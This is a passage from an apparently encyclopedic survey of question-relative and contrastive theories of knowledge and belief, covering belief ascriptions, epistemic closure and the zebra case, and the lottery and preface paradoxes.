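Here the question is whether Ann is six. The formula is like the one Holguín uses for knowledge, and Blumberg and Lederman acknowledge his influence.

They use a question because the speaker may not know what information to add. Suppose a doctor thinks that people with blood type AB should avoid gluten and people with type O should eat it. Fred has one of these types, but his friends don't know which. They can still say that the doctor might think he should avoid gluten, depending on his blood type. Adding a particular blood type would settle the doctor's view one way or the other.

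Adding the answer to what a person believes doesn't work if the two contradict each other. If Pete thinks there is only one six-year-old in the world, and it isn't Ann, no possible world fits both his beliefs and the answer, and he would count as believing everything. In their final version, Blumberg and Lederman therefore ask what Pete would believe if he revised his beliefs in light of the answer. They also need to explain why Jane can't say "Pete believes Ann is six", since the added information alone implies that Ann is six. They suggest that the report would be true but inappropriate, because we would learn nothing about Pete from it.

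Not everyone thinks that these reports involve a question. In *Belief or consequences*, Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) hold that the belief we report only has to be inferable from one the person has. Schwarz suggests that Pete has a belief about six-year-olds as a group, which we report as a belief about individual members. The data are also less clear than Ann's case suggests. Suppose Pete says that only two horses, Banjax and Tracer, have a chance of winning a race, and we learn that someone has given Banjax a tranquilliser. Blumberg and Lederman's rule implies that we can say Pete thinks Tracer will win, but some of the people they asked found this unacceptable.

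If the proposal is right, "believe" often doesn't stand for the mental state that interests philosophers of mind. Blumberg and Lederman write "believe\*" for that state. Pete doesn't believe\* anything about Ann, and he presumably doesn't believe that he believes she can learn tennis.

### Ascribers who seem to disagree

Weatherson tests Type B views by looking at how we answer questions. Suppose Moriarty is preparing for both a meeting and a raid on Scotland Yard. Watson, who has to follow him to the meeting, asks "Is Moriarty ready?" and Holmes says yes. Inspector Lestrade, who is worried about the raid, asks the same question and Holmes says no. Holmes could also have asked either of them "Ready for what?"

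"Know" seems to work differently in an example where Moriarty has made two educated guesses, that Holmes has set a trap for him and that it was Watson who took back some gold. The trap matters to Holmes and Moriarty, while the gold matters only to Watson. When Watson asks, it seems right for Holmes to say that Moriarty is only guessing about the trap but does know about the gold. Holmes ignores how much the gold matters to Watson, and it would be odd for him to reply "How much does it matter to you?" Weatherson explains this by saying that people regard those with different standards for knowledge as mistaken, but not those who care about different preparations.

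Weatherson thinks his argument works equally well if what matters is which possibilities people are considering. But Mary's case seems to count against this. If someone asks "Does Mary know that Peter stole the rubies?", we can sensibly reply "Do you mean, does she know it was him, or does she know it was rubies?" We might say yes to the officer and no to the insurer, and neither has to think the other is wrong once he hears what the other wanted to find out. So the argument is much stronger against the idea that the ascriber's stakes set the standard than against the idea that the ascriber's conversation supplies the question.

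Blumberg and Lederman discuss a more dramatic example from Ernest Sosa. A respected citizen called Fiery secretly starts fires, and the town knows the culprit only as the Metropolis Pyromaniac. After the police chief says on television that the Pyromaniac laid the latest fire, an accomplice congratulates Fiery's wife: "Everyone knows that Fiery laid last night's fire." Fiery's wife later reassures their son: "No one knows that Fiery laid last night's fire." Both remarks seem true, though nobody in town learned or forgot anything between them.

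On a Type A view, the officer and the insurer disagree about a single fact, and which of them is right depends on what Mary is wondering about, which neither would think to check. Schaffer and Knobe's experiments also favour the view that the ascriber's question counts. People's ratings of the same sentence changed with what everyone in the story was asking, although Mary's evidence stayed the same and she had no new decision to make. (Some participants may have taken "everyone" to include Mary.) A Type C view lets the insurer say that the officer spoke falsely, but that seems unfair to the officer, who was only talking about who did it.

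A different argument for contextualism comes from sentences with "if". Saying "if *p*, then *q*" is usually strange when you know whether *p* is true. Yet "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did" sounds fine from people who would ordinarily count as knowing that Oswald shot him. Holguín (2020) argues that only contextualism about knowledge compellingly explains this.

### Passing knowledge on

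Suppose the novice who can tell a goldfinch from a raven says to a neighbour, "There's a goldfinch in the garden." The neighbour has been wondering whether the bird is a goldfinch or a canary. If we can pass on whatever we know just by saying it, she now knows the answer to a question the novice couldn't have answered.

Type A views face a similar objection, which philosophers call knowledge laundering. During the game, Anisa could ring a friend who has read the same book but isn't playing. The friend knows the date and tells her. Anisa would then get her knowledge back without better evidence. Piñeros Glasscock, in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering*, replies that the objection depends on faulty principles about how knowledge passes between people, and that these principles would cause trouble for any view.

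If knowledge is relative to questions, the obvious correction to the principle is that a speaker can pass on *p* as the answer to the hearer's question only if the speaker knows *p* as the answer to that question. But people seldom say which question they have settled, so the neighbour can't tell from the novice's remark whether to rely on it. This drawback is fairly true to life, since a careful neighbour would ask "Are you sure it isn't a canary?"

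If the ascriber's conversation supplies the question, the same difficulty affects reports of knowledge. "Mary knows that Peter stole the rubies" may be true in the officer's notes but false when a clerk copies it into the insurer's file on the missing jewels.

### A subject who must act

The ascriber's question is least useful when we want to explain what someone does. When Juliet stops dialling, nobody is talking about her, so there is no ascriber's question to explain why she stops. Someone who only wants to know when Agincourt was may truly say that Anisa knows, but this doesn't tell us which colour she should choose. Revisionist reports are no better as a guide to action. In an example Blumberg and Lederman take from Ethan Jerzak, a shopper who knows nothing about wine is choosing between a Pinot Noir and a Malbec for a party. An onlooker who knows that the other guests prefer Pinot Noir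 can think "That person wants to buy the Pinot Noir." This thought may be true even if the shopper buys the Malbec.

Weatherson argues that we would have little use for a word whose application depends on the interests of the person using it, while a word that depends on the subject's interests helps us assess her reasoning. But Schaffer has already described a use for the first kind of word: it helps us find people who can answer our questions. We want to find such people as well as assess reasoning, so the ascriber's question may be the right one for a theory of the word "know", while the question that the subject's decision raises may be the right one for a theory of the mind.

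### What several people believe together

When we report what a group believes, its members may have been considering different questions. Flor uses such reports in *Questions in belief ascriptions* to argue that the meaning of "think" involves a question. Suppose Sarah's three cousins wrongly believe that she has a girlfriend. Ann and Beth think the girlfriend is French, Chloe thinks she is a painter, and none of them has a more specific view. Some speakers accept "Sarah's cousins think she is dating a French painter", although none of the cousins thinks this. Some also seem to accept such reports with "know" when the separate beliefs are knowledge.

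But we can't always add beliefs together like this. Suppose Ann thinks that every dog at a party will play with Jane, and Beth thinks that Fido will be the only dog there. These beliefs together imply that Fido will play with Jane, but "Ann and Beth think Fido will play with Jane" seems false. According to Flor, beliefs add up only if they answer the same question. The cousins all have a view on what kind of person Sarah is dating, while Ann and Beth have answered different questions about the dogs. The conversation usually supplies the question, but a speaker can state it, as in "As far as who Jane is dating, Ann thinks …"

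The rule needs an addition, because two people can both have a view on where Jane is from without sharing a belief that she is French. If Ann thinks that Jane is Dutch or French and Beth thinks that Jane is French, we can't say that Ann and Beth think she is French. Flor therefore counts each possibility that somebody leaves open as a separate contribution to the group's belief, so the possibility that Jane is Dutch is still included.

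It is also unclear whether the dog beliefs answer different questions. If "a French one" and "a painter" both answer "what kind of person is Sarah dating?", then "one where every dog plays with Jane" and "one where Fido is the only dog" both seem to answer "what kind of party will it be?" Flor would need to explain why the conversation can supply the question about the girlfriend but not the one about the party. Otherwise we are just deciding whether the beliefs share a question by whether the report sounds true.

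### Can a theorist choose any question?

The same charge applies to every theory that doesn't specify which question counts. Blumberg and Lederman don't say how the context determines the question, which they call "an important lacuna" in their account. They doubt that it is always the question under discussion, because Jane can still report Pete's view when she and Ann's father are already convinced that Ann can learn. In *Perspectivism*, Goodman and Lederman defend a different contextualist theory of such reports, but concede that it would be untenable without constraints on what the context can supply.

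Goodman and Salow admit that their theory's predictions are "highly sensitive" to the choice of question. They call the status of the question an urgent problem and leave it for future work, though they prefer to let the question vary with the context of the sentence about belief. Meanwhile, they reply that we can work out what the theory predicts for each question and compare this with our judgements about what people believe.

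This does rule out some questions. Suppose a bag contains either five red and five black balls, or six red and four black. You draw a ball, put it back, and repeat. If the question is just whether the bag has more red balls than black, you can eventually come to believe that it does, but you can't believe in advance that your first twenty draws won't all be black. So we sometimes need a finer question, though asking for the exact sequence of draws can be too fine, as it was for the 100 coin flips.

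We can use judgements about cases to rule out questions that are too coarse or too fine. But these judgements test the theory only if we use some to choose the question and others to check the theory's further predictions. If we choose a new question for each judgement, the theory will fit any judgement we make.

A rule that doesn't depend on the verdict we want would be better. Hoek has one for decisions, and linguists can often identify a conversation's question from stress or from what someone has just asked. But such rules can also remove a way of avoiding a wrong verdict. Goodman and Salow could avoid the one about the friends and the Ford if no context supplied a yes-or-no question. But people discuss such questions, wonder about them, bet on them, and report who knows the answers, so each of the four candidates can supply one.

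## Does deduction still extend knowledge?

A visitor to a zoo sees animals that look like zebras in a pen labeled "Zebras", so she seems to know that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they aren't mules cleverly painted to look like zebras. But Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, argues that she doesn't know that they aren't painted mules, because painted mules would look the same and she hasn't examined the animals closely or asked the staff. He grants that a zoo is unlikely to disguise mules as zebras, but he doesn't think this is enough for her to know that it hasn't.

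We now have three plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. The visitor knows that the animals are zebras.
2. She isn't in a position to know that they aren't painted mules.
3. Whoever knows something is in a position to know whatever it entails (single-premise closure).

A sceptic rejects the first claim. Philosophers who follow G. E. Moore reject the second, because they think she can work out from what she knows that the animals aren't painted mules. Dretske rejects closure.

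If knowledge is relative to a question, closure may hold as long as the question stays the same, and only seem to fail here because thinking about painted mules changes the question. Some defenders of the question-relative view accept this, while others agree with Dretske that closure needs restricting.

### Why Dretske gives up closure

Dretske compares "know" with other expressions that take a "that" clause. It would be strange that tomatoes were growing in your apple tree, but not strange that physical objects were growing there, even though tomatoes are physical objects. Regret behaves similarly, and it comes up in a later debate, *Is Knowledge Closed under Known Entailment?* (2014). Someone can regret that her leg is broken without regretting that she has a leg.

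He thinks "know" carries over to more consequences than these expressions do. Someone who knows that *p* and *q* are both true knows that *q* is true, and someone who knows that *p* is true knows that *p* or *q* is true. But he thinks knowledge, like explanation, doesn't always carry over to the denial of a far-fetched alternative. Suppose Brenda didn't order dessert because she was full. This explains why she didn't order some and eat it, but not why she didn't order some and throw it at the waiter, even though she can't have thrown dessert she didn't order. In the same way, the visitor knows that the animals are zebras as opposed to certain relevant alternatives, which don't include painted mules.

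Dretske admits that an argument from analogy is weak. His is especially weak because we expect to learn new facts by deduction, as mathematicians do, but we don't expect to explain a new fact just by deducing it from one we have already explained.

In *Against Knowledge Closure*, Alspector-Kelly gives a different reason to doubt closure. A driver sees from her fuel gauge that the tank is empty. She can learn this only if the needle isn't stuck, but it seems she needn't know that it isn't. If the tank is empty, then the needle isn't stuck on "E" with fuel still in the tank, so closure implies that she is in a position to know this too, just from looking at the gauge. It would be odd if she could find this out from the gauge but couldn't find out whether the needle was stuck. Alspector-Kelly offers this as a motive for resisting closure, not a proof that it is false. He suggests that closure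 may be like Euclid's parallel postulate, which describes nearby space well without being true of the whole universe.

Deduction usually extends knowledge, so anyone who rejects closure has to say when it does. Saul Kripke joked that otherwise we could accuse anybody who proves something from known premises of the fallacy of giving a valid argument. Dretske answers that knowledge carries over to the denial of an alternative if that alternative was already relevant. He calls an alternative relevant if it might have obtained had things been different, but concedes that this isn't very illuminating.

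### Keeping the question fixed

Stine (1976) agrees with Dretske that we can know that an animal is a zebra without any particular evidence that it isn't a painted mule. But she also introduced the contextualist idea that closure holds as long as the relevant alternatives stay the same.

This follows from the semantics that Schaffer later developed with Szabó. The visitor knows *p* only if *p* is true in every world that the question covers and her evidence leaves open. If *p* entails *q*, then *q* is true in all those worlds too. So if the question is whether the animals are zebras or giraffes, she knows that they are zebras and satisfies the same condition for knowing that they aren't painted mules. If the question also covers painted mules, she knows neither. On this view, Dretske's first two claims both seem true only because we judge them relative to different questions.

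Schaffer (2007), in *Closure, Contrast, and Answer*, objects that this kind of closure makes some knowledge too easy to get. The question of whether the animals are zebras or giraffes covers no worlds in which they are painted mules. The visitor therefore has nothing to rule out in order to know that they aren't painted mules, and this would be so even if she were blindfolded. His later semantics with Szabó seems to face the same objection. It requires her belief to be based on her evidence, but it is hard to see what that evidence would be.

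A contextualist could reply that nobody can truly *say* that the visitor knows this, because mentioning painted mules brings them into the question, as Lewis's Rule of Attention implies. But then deduction doesn't help her much, because she stops counting as knowing the conclusion as soon as she considers it. Peter Hawke argues that Lewis therefore effectively denies closure. Hawke thinks what matters is whether someone's evidence is enough for her to know the conclusion when she has it explicitly in mind.

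The dispute depends partly on how we state closure. John Hawthorne's popular version, which Alspector-Kelly also discusses, applies only to people who keep their knowledge of the premise while they draw the conclusion. If thinking about painted mules makes the visitor lose her knowledge that the animals are zebras, her case isn't a counterexample. In *Closure and Transmission Again*, Wright (2022) distinguishes this version from a principle about what is knowable: if *P* is knowable, and can be known to entail *Q*, then *Q* is knowable too. This principle doesn't require the visitor to keep her knowledge of the premise while she reasons, so the contextualist has to add that *P* and *Q* must be knowable relative to the same question.

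Goodman and Salow's theory also preserves closure for each question, even when painted mules are among the possible answers. Suppose the question is what the animals are, and the visitor's evidence makes it 99.9 per cent probable that they are zebras. With a threshold of 99 per cent, she rules out every other answer. If they are zebras, she knows that they are and that they aren't painted mules. This contradicts Dretske's second claim. The drawback is that she can know they aren't painted mules just because painted mules are improbable, much as someone can know that her lottery ticket won't win if the question is only whether it will.

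### Rules for contrasts

Schaffer's own proposal in 2007 was to replace closure with rules for knowing one thing rather than another. Because this kind of knowledge requires eliminating the contrast, we can find the rules by asking which other questions someone could answer once she has eliminated it. He proposes four:

| Rule | If she knows that the murderer is | she is in a position to know that it is |
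|---|---|---|
| Expand-*p* | Scarlet rather than Mustard | Scarlet or Peacock, rather than Mustard |
| Contract-*q* | Scarlet rather than Peacock or Mustard | Scarlet rather than Peacock |
| Intersect-*p* | Scarlet or Peacock, rather than Mustard; and Scarlet or Green, rather than Mustard | Scarlet rather than Mustard |
| Union-*q* | Scarlet rather than Peacock; and Scarlet rather than Mustard | Scarlet rather than Peacock or Mustard |

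The first two rules extend a single piece of knowledge, and each has a condition. Expand-*p* lets us weaken what she knows from *p*₁ to *p*₂ as long as *p*₂ doesn't overlap the contrast:

*p*₁ ⊆ *p*₂ and *p*₂ ∩ *q* = ∅

Without the second part, she could know that the murderer is Scarlet or Mustard, rather than Mustard, which makes no sense. Contract-*q* lets us shrink the contrast from *q*₁ to *q*₂, but not to nothing:

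*q*₂ ⊆ *q*₁ and *q*₂ ≠ ∅

A question with only one possible answer isn't a genuine question.

There is no rule for replacing one contrast with another, since she can eliminate Mustard without learning anything about Green. Such a rule would also bring back the problem of convergent knowledge.

Schaffer applies this to the zoo. The visitor knows that the animals are zebras rather than ordinary mules, but not that they are zebras rather than painted mules. By Expand-*p*, she can conclude that they aren't ordinary mules, rather than that they are. But she can't conclude that they aren't painted mules rather than that they are ordinary mules, because ordinary mules aren't painted mules either, so the two options overlap. To know that the animals aren't painted mules, she needs a contrast in which they are, and she can't eliminate any such contrast by looking. She can't add one by Union-*q* either,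 because she would first have to know that the animals are zebras rather than painted mules.

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that contrastivists can't preserve closure, although he also develops a response on their behalf. In one of his examples, which Schaffer discusses, someone knows that Fido is a dog rather than a cat. That person should be able to infer that Fido is an animal, but it is unclear what it could mean to know that he is an animal rather than a cat. Schaffer replies that it means nothing, which is why Expand-*p* doesn't allow the inference.

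This avoids the nonsensical conclusion, but it doesn't explain how she can know that Fido is an animal. She needs a contrast that isn't an animal, such as a robot. If she originally knew that Fido was a dog rather than a cat or a robot, she can drop the cat from the contrast and then conclude that he is an animal rather than a robot. If she could rule out only a cat, she can't draw that conclusion. This result is defensible, but it means that even the inference from "dog" to "animal" depends on what else she can rule out.

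Mathematics is a harder case. Schaffer wants someone who knows that 2 + 2 is 4 rather than any other number to be able to prove that it is 3 + 1 rather than any other number. But there is no possible world in which 2 + 2 is any other number, so the contrast is empty, and his rules don't allow empty contrasts. He rightly says that mathematics causes trouble for everyone who treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, but he still needs a different account of propositions before his rules can cover proofs.

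In *The Erotetic Epistemology*, Buenting (2011) defends contrastive knowledge against its critics but argues that some questions don't fit the contrastive model. If so, a complete question-relative theory would need further rules for those questions.

### The argument from conjunction

We can also apply Hoek's argument about believing "*p* and *q*" to knowledge, where it seems to show that closure can't fail. Let *p* be that the animals are zebras and *q* that they aren't painted mules.

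1. The visitor knows *p*.
2. Because *p* entails *q*, *p* and "*p* and *q*" are equivalent: they are true in exactly the same worlds.
3. If two claims are equivalent, whoever knows one knows the other. So she knows "*p* and *q*".
4. Whoever knows "*p* and *q*" knows *q*. So she knows *q*.

The argument ignores failures to notice an entailment, which aren't at issue here.

Dretske accepts step 4, so he has to reject step 3 and say that the visitor knows that the animals are zebras but doesn't know that they are zebras and not painted mules. If propositions are sets of worlds, this is impossible, because both sentences express the same proposition. He has to either draw finer distinctions between the things people know or say that the longer sentence brings in new alternatives.

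He also faces a second version of the argument, which doesn't use conjunctions, because he thinks that whoever knows *p* knows "*p* or *q*". When *p* entails *q*, "*p* or *q*" is true in the same worlds as *q*. So if knowledge carries over between equivalent claims, whoever knows *p* also knows *q*.

Robert Nozick's theory leads him to reject step 4. He held, roughly, that a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. If the animals weren't zebras, the pen would probably contain some other ordinary animal, and the visitor wouldn't think they were zebras. If "they are zebras and not painted mules" were false, the most likely reason would again be that the pen contained some other ordinary animal, so she wouldn't believe that either. But if "they aren't painted mules" were false, she would still believe it. On Nozick's theory, she can therefore know the conjunction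 without knowing its second half. Most philosophers think this result refutes the theory.

Schaffer can accept step 3. If the contrast is ordinary mules, the visitor knows both *p* and "*p* and *q*" rather than the contrast. She can't know *q* rather than the contrast, because *q* is true of ordinary mules. If the contrast is painted mules, she knows neither *p* nor *q*. So step 4 fails for Schaffer too, but only when its conclusion doesn't answer a genuine question. This is less serious than Nozick's problem, though Schaffer still has to say that someone can know a conjunction relative to a contrast without being able to know one of its halves relative to the same contrast.

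### From the whole to its parts

In "Knowing That and Knowing About", a chapter of his book *Aboutness*, Stephen Yablo accepts that knowledge carries over to some consequences but not others. He explains the difference by what sentences are about. On his view, what someone knows depends on how a claim is true or false in various worlds, as well as on which worlds it is true in. The parts of a claim are the consequences that introduce no new subject matter, and someone who knows the claim also knows its parts.

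For example, "Mary is a lawyer" is part of "Mary is a lawyer and a mother". But "the animals aren't mules painted to look like zebras" isn't part of "the animals are zebras", because it introduces the subject of disguises. Yablo can therefore reject step 3 of the argument and explain why. "They are zebras" and "they are zebras and not painted mules" are true in the same worlds but have different subject matters, so we have to give up identifying what someone knows with a set of worlds. Hoek has a similar rule, that people believe the parts of what they believe, but for him the parts are answers to coarser questions.

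Elgin defends the related principle that whoever knows something knows all its "analytic parts". Such principles are appealing because they keep the least controversial inferences, like the one from a conjunction to one of its halves, without bringing back the inference about painted mules.

### Questions or topics?

Hawke asks whether Schaffer and Yablo draw the line in the right place. He thinks we should be able to infer *p* from "*p* and *q*", and also "*p* or *q*" from "*p* and *q*", since neither inference leads to scepticism by itself. But we shouldn't always be able to infer from *p* that it isn't the case that *r* is true and *p* is false. For instance, the visitor could then conclude that the animals aren't painted mules that fail to be zebras. Every painted mule fails to be a zebra, so this is just the conclusion we were trying to avoid. (Sherrilyn Roush disagrees about a similar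 example. She thinks that someone who knows she has hands trivially knows that she isn't a handless brain in a vat, because she isn't a handless anything.)

The table gives the results when Hawke turns each theory into a formal one. The last column is his own theory.

| Inference | Should it hold, according to Hawke? | Schaffer | Yablo | Hawke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*p* and *q*", so *p* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
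| "*p* and *q*", so "*p* or *q*" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *p*, so not (*r* and not *p*) | No | Yes | No | No |
| *p*, so "*p* or *q*" | Disputed | Yes | No | No |

The result against Schaffer is weaker than it looks. Hawke adds rules for deriving the contrast of a complex sentence from the contrasts of its parts, and acknowledges that they go beyond anything Schaffer says. Suppose the contrast for "they are zebras" is that they are ordinary mules. Under Hawke's rules, the contrast for "they aren't painted mules that fail to be zebras" is that they are both ordinary mules and painted mules. That is impossible, so the visitor has nothing to eliminate and automatically counts as knowing the sentence. But Schaffer doesn't allow empty contrasts, so he can reject this result. He would then have to give a different account of how complex sentences get their contrasts, or say that the conversation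 alone determines them.

To see why Yablo's theory has trouble, suppose Mary has told you that she is a lawyer and a professor. If she weren't a lawyer, or weren't a professor, she would have said so. But if she were neither, she would be the sort of person who lies about her career, and she would have told you the same thing. As Hawke formalises the theory, you know "Mary is a lawyer and a professor" because your evidence would have been different if either half had been false. But you don't know "Mary is a lawyer or a professor", because it is false only if both halves are false, and then your evidence would have been the same. This is clearly the wrong result. However, Yablo offers two accounts of subject matter, and Hawke tests only one of them, with a rule for ruling out possibilities that differs somewhat from Yablo's.

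Hawke's solution is to make subject matter depend only on the simplest claims in a sentence. "Mary is a lawyer and a professor" and "Mary is a lawyer or a professor" are about the same thing, because "and" and "or" don't add a topic. To know either sentence, you have to rule out every combination of truth values for the two simple claims that would make it false. Someone who knows a sentence also knows whatever follows from it by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", as long as the conclusion contains no new simple claims.

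This gives Hawke the results he wants, but it also means that someone can know *p* without being in a position to know "*p* or *q*". In Dretske's example, you know that Harold sent the neighbour an expensive gift. It might be misleading to tell Jim's wife that you know it was either Jim or Harold, but Dretske thinks you do know it. Hawke has to say that you might not, because "Jim or Harold" introduces a claim about Jim. Dretske's verdict seems right, because if you know that it was Harold, you can surely say whether it was one of the two.

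Teague worries more generally that using questions to limit closure leaves a similar problem for attitudes to questions themselves, such as wondering. For instance, Joe couldn't wonder whether his box holds thirteen dozen eggs without wondering whether it holds 156, because these questions divide the possible worlds in the same way. Making knowledge relative to questions doesn't solve this problem, and it is much less natural to say that people wonder about a question only relative to another question.

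### Sentences that sound absurd

If Dretske is right, it should be fine to say "She knows they're zebras, but she doesn't know that they aren't painted mules." But this sounds terrible. Keith DeRose calls such sentences "abominable conjunctions", and many philosophers think they are a strong reason to keep closure.

Dretske later replied that such sentences violate our expectations about conversation but can still be true. Hawke adds that in everyday life deduction nearly always extends knowledge, so we aren't used to hearing about exceptions. This may explain why the sentence is surprising, but not why it sounds like a contradiction. When someone points out that the animals could be painted mules, the visitor would naturally take back her claim and say, "I suppose I don't know that they're zebras, then." If both halves of the original sentence were true, she wouldn't need to take anything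 back.

Schaffer argues that no single contrast makes "she knows they're zebras, but she doesn't know that they aren't painted mules" true. The second half concerns a genuine question only if the contrast is that they are painted mules of some kind. But with that contrast, the first half is true only if she can rule out that they are painted mules, and she can't.

This doesn't rule out giving each half a different contrast. Schaffer needs contrasts to be able to change within a sentence, because he relied on this to explain "On every test, Mikey knows that the drink is Coke". So he has to say why we don't hear "she knows they're zebras" as being about ordinary mules and the rest of the sentence as being about painted ones. Perhaps we don't because "on every test" signals that the alternatives will change, and nothing in the sentence about zebras does. This fits the fact that the sentence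 no longer sounds absurd once we state the alternatives, as in "She knows whether they're zebras or ordinary mules, but not whether they're zebras or painted mules."

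## Can separate pieces of knowledge be combined?

The zoo visitor starts from one thing she knows and asks what follows from it. Someone who combines many things she knows faces a further problem, because each may carry a small risk of error. If a hundred independent claims are each 99 per cent probable, the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Suppose someone knows all hundred claims. By conjunction closure, she is in a position to know that they are all true. But if knowledge requires a probability of at least, say, 95 per cent, she isn't. So if she does know all hundred, we must reject either conjunction closure or the threshold. If we keep both, she can know at most five of the claims together, since the probability that five are all true is 95.1 per cent and the probability that six are is 94.1 per cent.

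On the question-relative view, we can keep both principles without denying that she knows each claim. Goodman and Salow hold that conjunction closure applies to what she knows relative to any one question. But there may be no single question relative to which she knows everything she knows relative to different questions. She can then know the answer to each of a hundred questions without being in a position to know the conjunction of those answers.

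### The lottery

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is about belief. It imagines a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket is 99.9 per cent likely to lose, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But you also know that one will win, so your beliefs can't all be true.

On Goodman and Salow's theory, you can know that a particular ticket will lose if the question is whether it will win, but not if the question is which ticket will win. You can combine a few of these answers by asking a broader question. Suppose the threshold for knowledge is 99 per cent, and the question is "will any of tickets 1 to 10 win?" The answer "no" is 99 per cent probable, so relative to that question you can know that all ten will lose. If the question also includes an eleventh ticket, the probability of "no" falls below the threshold.

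Lewis used his Rule of Resemblance to explain why nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket will lose. Benton, in *Lotteries and Prefaces*, points out that this explanation works only if there is a winner. In many real lotteries, the number drawn may belong to nobody. When that happens, Lewis seems to have to say that we knew every ticket would lose.

Goodman and Salow's theory can avoid this. Suppose the question is who, if anyone, will win, and the chance that nobody will is 50 per cent. "Nobody" is the most probable answer but falls short of the threshold, and because the tickets are equally likely to win, you have to add them all at once. You therefore have no view about whether any particular ticket will win, whether or not there turns out to be a winner. The theory doesn't explain why we are so reluctant to say "you know that ticket 7 will lose" when somebody has asked only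 about ticket 7.

### A book with one mistake

We could dismiss the lottery case by insisting that nobody knows which tickets will lose. The preface paradox is harder to dismiss, because it involves the kind of claim people ordinarily know. In David Makinson's original 1965 version, an author has good reason to believe every claim in her book. But readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also has good reason to believe that this one contains a mistake.

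Hong turns this into a paradox about knowledge. Xin writes a book of things she takes herself to know. She has learned some by looking (there is a dog in her backyard), some from other people (the Battle of Hastings was in 1066) and some by proof (the square root of 2 is irrational). She expects to have made a few mistakes. Then God tells her that every claim in the book is true except one.

If Xin knows all the true claims, and knows that exactly one claim is false, she can deduce which one it is. It must be the one that is left over. But surely she can't find her mistake just by thinking about it. Hong concludes that these four assumptions are inconsistent:

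- *Closure.* Xin is in a position to know whatever follows from the things she knows, taken together.
- *Xin knows a lot.* She knows every true claim in the book.
- *Xin is fallible.* She doesn't know that the false claim is false.
- *No loss, no gain.* She could learn that exactly one claim is false without losing her knowledge of any of the others, and without coming to be in a position to know which one is false.

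Hong rejects the assumption that Xin knows a lot. The obvious alternative is to say that she did know all the true claims, but that God's news destroyed some of this knowledge. Hong thinks this would be very strange. Suppose the book contains a thousand independent claims, each with a probability of 99 per cent. Xin should expect about ten mistakes, so learning that there is only one raises the probability of each claim to 99.9 per cent. (In a book of only three claims, the same news would lower it to 67 per cent, and it would be no surprise if she lost her knowledge.)

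He gives the example of a birthday party. A thousand reliable friends have told you whether they are coming, and you expect a few of them to change their minds. If you know that John will be there, it is hard to believe that you would stop knowing it when you learn that only one friend will change his mind.

### Why other kinds of contextualism don't help

To solve the paradox, a contextualist must hold that, for each of the true claims, "Xin knows this claim" is true in some conversation. But the contextualist must also hold that these sentences are never all true in the same conversation, because otherwise closure would imply that Xin can identify her mistake.

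Contextualists who say that the standard for knowledge rises and falls can't provide this, because their standard applies to every claim at once. If Xin's evidence is equally good for every true claim, she knows all of them or none. They could say that the standard rises sharply when we ask whether Xin can tell which claim is false. But we deny that she can tell because she believes the false claim, not because we have become sceptics who doubt that she knows her own name.

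A case of Hawthorne's, which Benton retells, shows how bad the result can be. Joe has thousands of friends, who all hold tickets in a lottery, and a stranger holds the only other ticket. In a conversation where nobody is thinking about lotteries, we can truly say that Joe knows of each friend that he or she can't afford a safari this year. By closure, Joe is then in a position to know that none of his friends will win, and so that the stranger will.

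Lewis's version of contextualism does a little better. In some conversations, the possibility that one of Xin's true claims is wrong would resemble her actual mistake too closely for us to ignore. But suppose the mistake is about the weather and all the other claims are about major historical events. In some conversations that resemblance won't stand out, and in those she knows all the true claims together.

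Hawthorne suggests an extra rule for Lewis. If someone is confident enough of a proposition, or ought to be, we may not ignore every way in which it could be true. Xin should be 99.9 per cent confident that the false claim is one of the 999 that are in fact true, so we can't ignore all the possibilities in which it is. Hong objects that her evidence might still rule out the ones that we don't ignore. Suppose one of her claims is that a friend has sent her a program that prints *Hamlet*. If the friend wonders whether it was really a random text generator, we can't ignore that possibility, but Xin can rule it out by running the program a few times. (A strict Lewisian would say she can't, because a random generator could produce *Hamlet* every time. Hong finds this too extreme.)

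So it isn't enough to limit how many possibilities we can ignore in a conversation. Hong's solution is to limit how many possibilities Xin can rule out.

### Hong's model

Hong counts one answer to a question as much more plausible than another if it is more than ten times as probable. To find what someone is justified in believing, we start with the most probable answer and include any others that aren't much less plausible than it. If the included answers have a total probability of about 91 per cent or less, we repeat the step with the remaining answers until the total is higher. The person's knowledge leaves open all the included answers, and any others that aren't much less plausible than the true one. The model therefore uses both probability ratios, as Lin and Kelly do, and total probabilities, as Goodman and Salow do.

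For example, suppose you are looking at a wall that seems red. It is 99 per cent likely to be red and just under 1 per cent likely to be white with trick lighting. There is also a tiny probability that you are a brain in a vat and there is no wall. If the wall is red, you know that it is. If it is white, you know only that you aren't a brain in a vat. If you are a brain in a vat, you know nothing about which of the three possibilities is true.

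The threshold is 91 per cent because, when a question has only two answers, one is more than ten times as probable as the other just when its probability exceeds 10/11. Without a threshold that high, someone for whom rain was 51 per cent probable might not know that it was raining when asked "is it raining?", but know it when asked to choose between rain, hail, snow and a dozen other kinds of weather.

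Relative to "is the first claim true?", Xin can rule out the possibilities in which it is false, but none of those in which it is true. The second claim is false in some of the remaining possibilities, so she knows the first claim but not the second. Relative to "is the second claim true?", she knows the second but not the first. She can also know several claims together if the question is whether they are all true. If the claims are independent and each is 99 per cent probable, she can know nine together. After God's news, she can know ninety, because the probability that the mistake is among any particular ninety is only 9 per cent. But she can't know that the false claim is false relative to any question, because the probability that it is false is only 0.1 per cent.

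We are all like Xin, so Hong concludes that in any one context we don't know much. He calls this view Socraticism, after Socrates, who was suspicious of people who claimed to know a great deal. Unlike a sceptic, Hong thinks we know some things we aren't certain of, and that most ordinary knowledge ascriptions are true in the contexts where we make them.

The limit on how much we know at once follows from conjunction closure and the threshold. The question only determines which few claims we know. The limit doesn't apply to certainties, because combining them adds no risk. Hong's conclusion is therefore much less dramatic if a person's evidence includes many facts about the world, such as that there is a dog in the yard, and not just how things look to her.

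### "Jill knows a lot about physics"

If nobody knows much in any context, it seems that "Jill knows a lot about physics" is never true. This would be awkward, because the sentence is useful to someone who needs a physics teacher.

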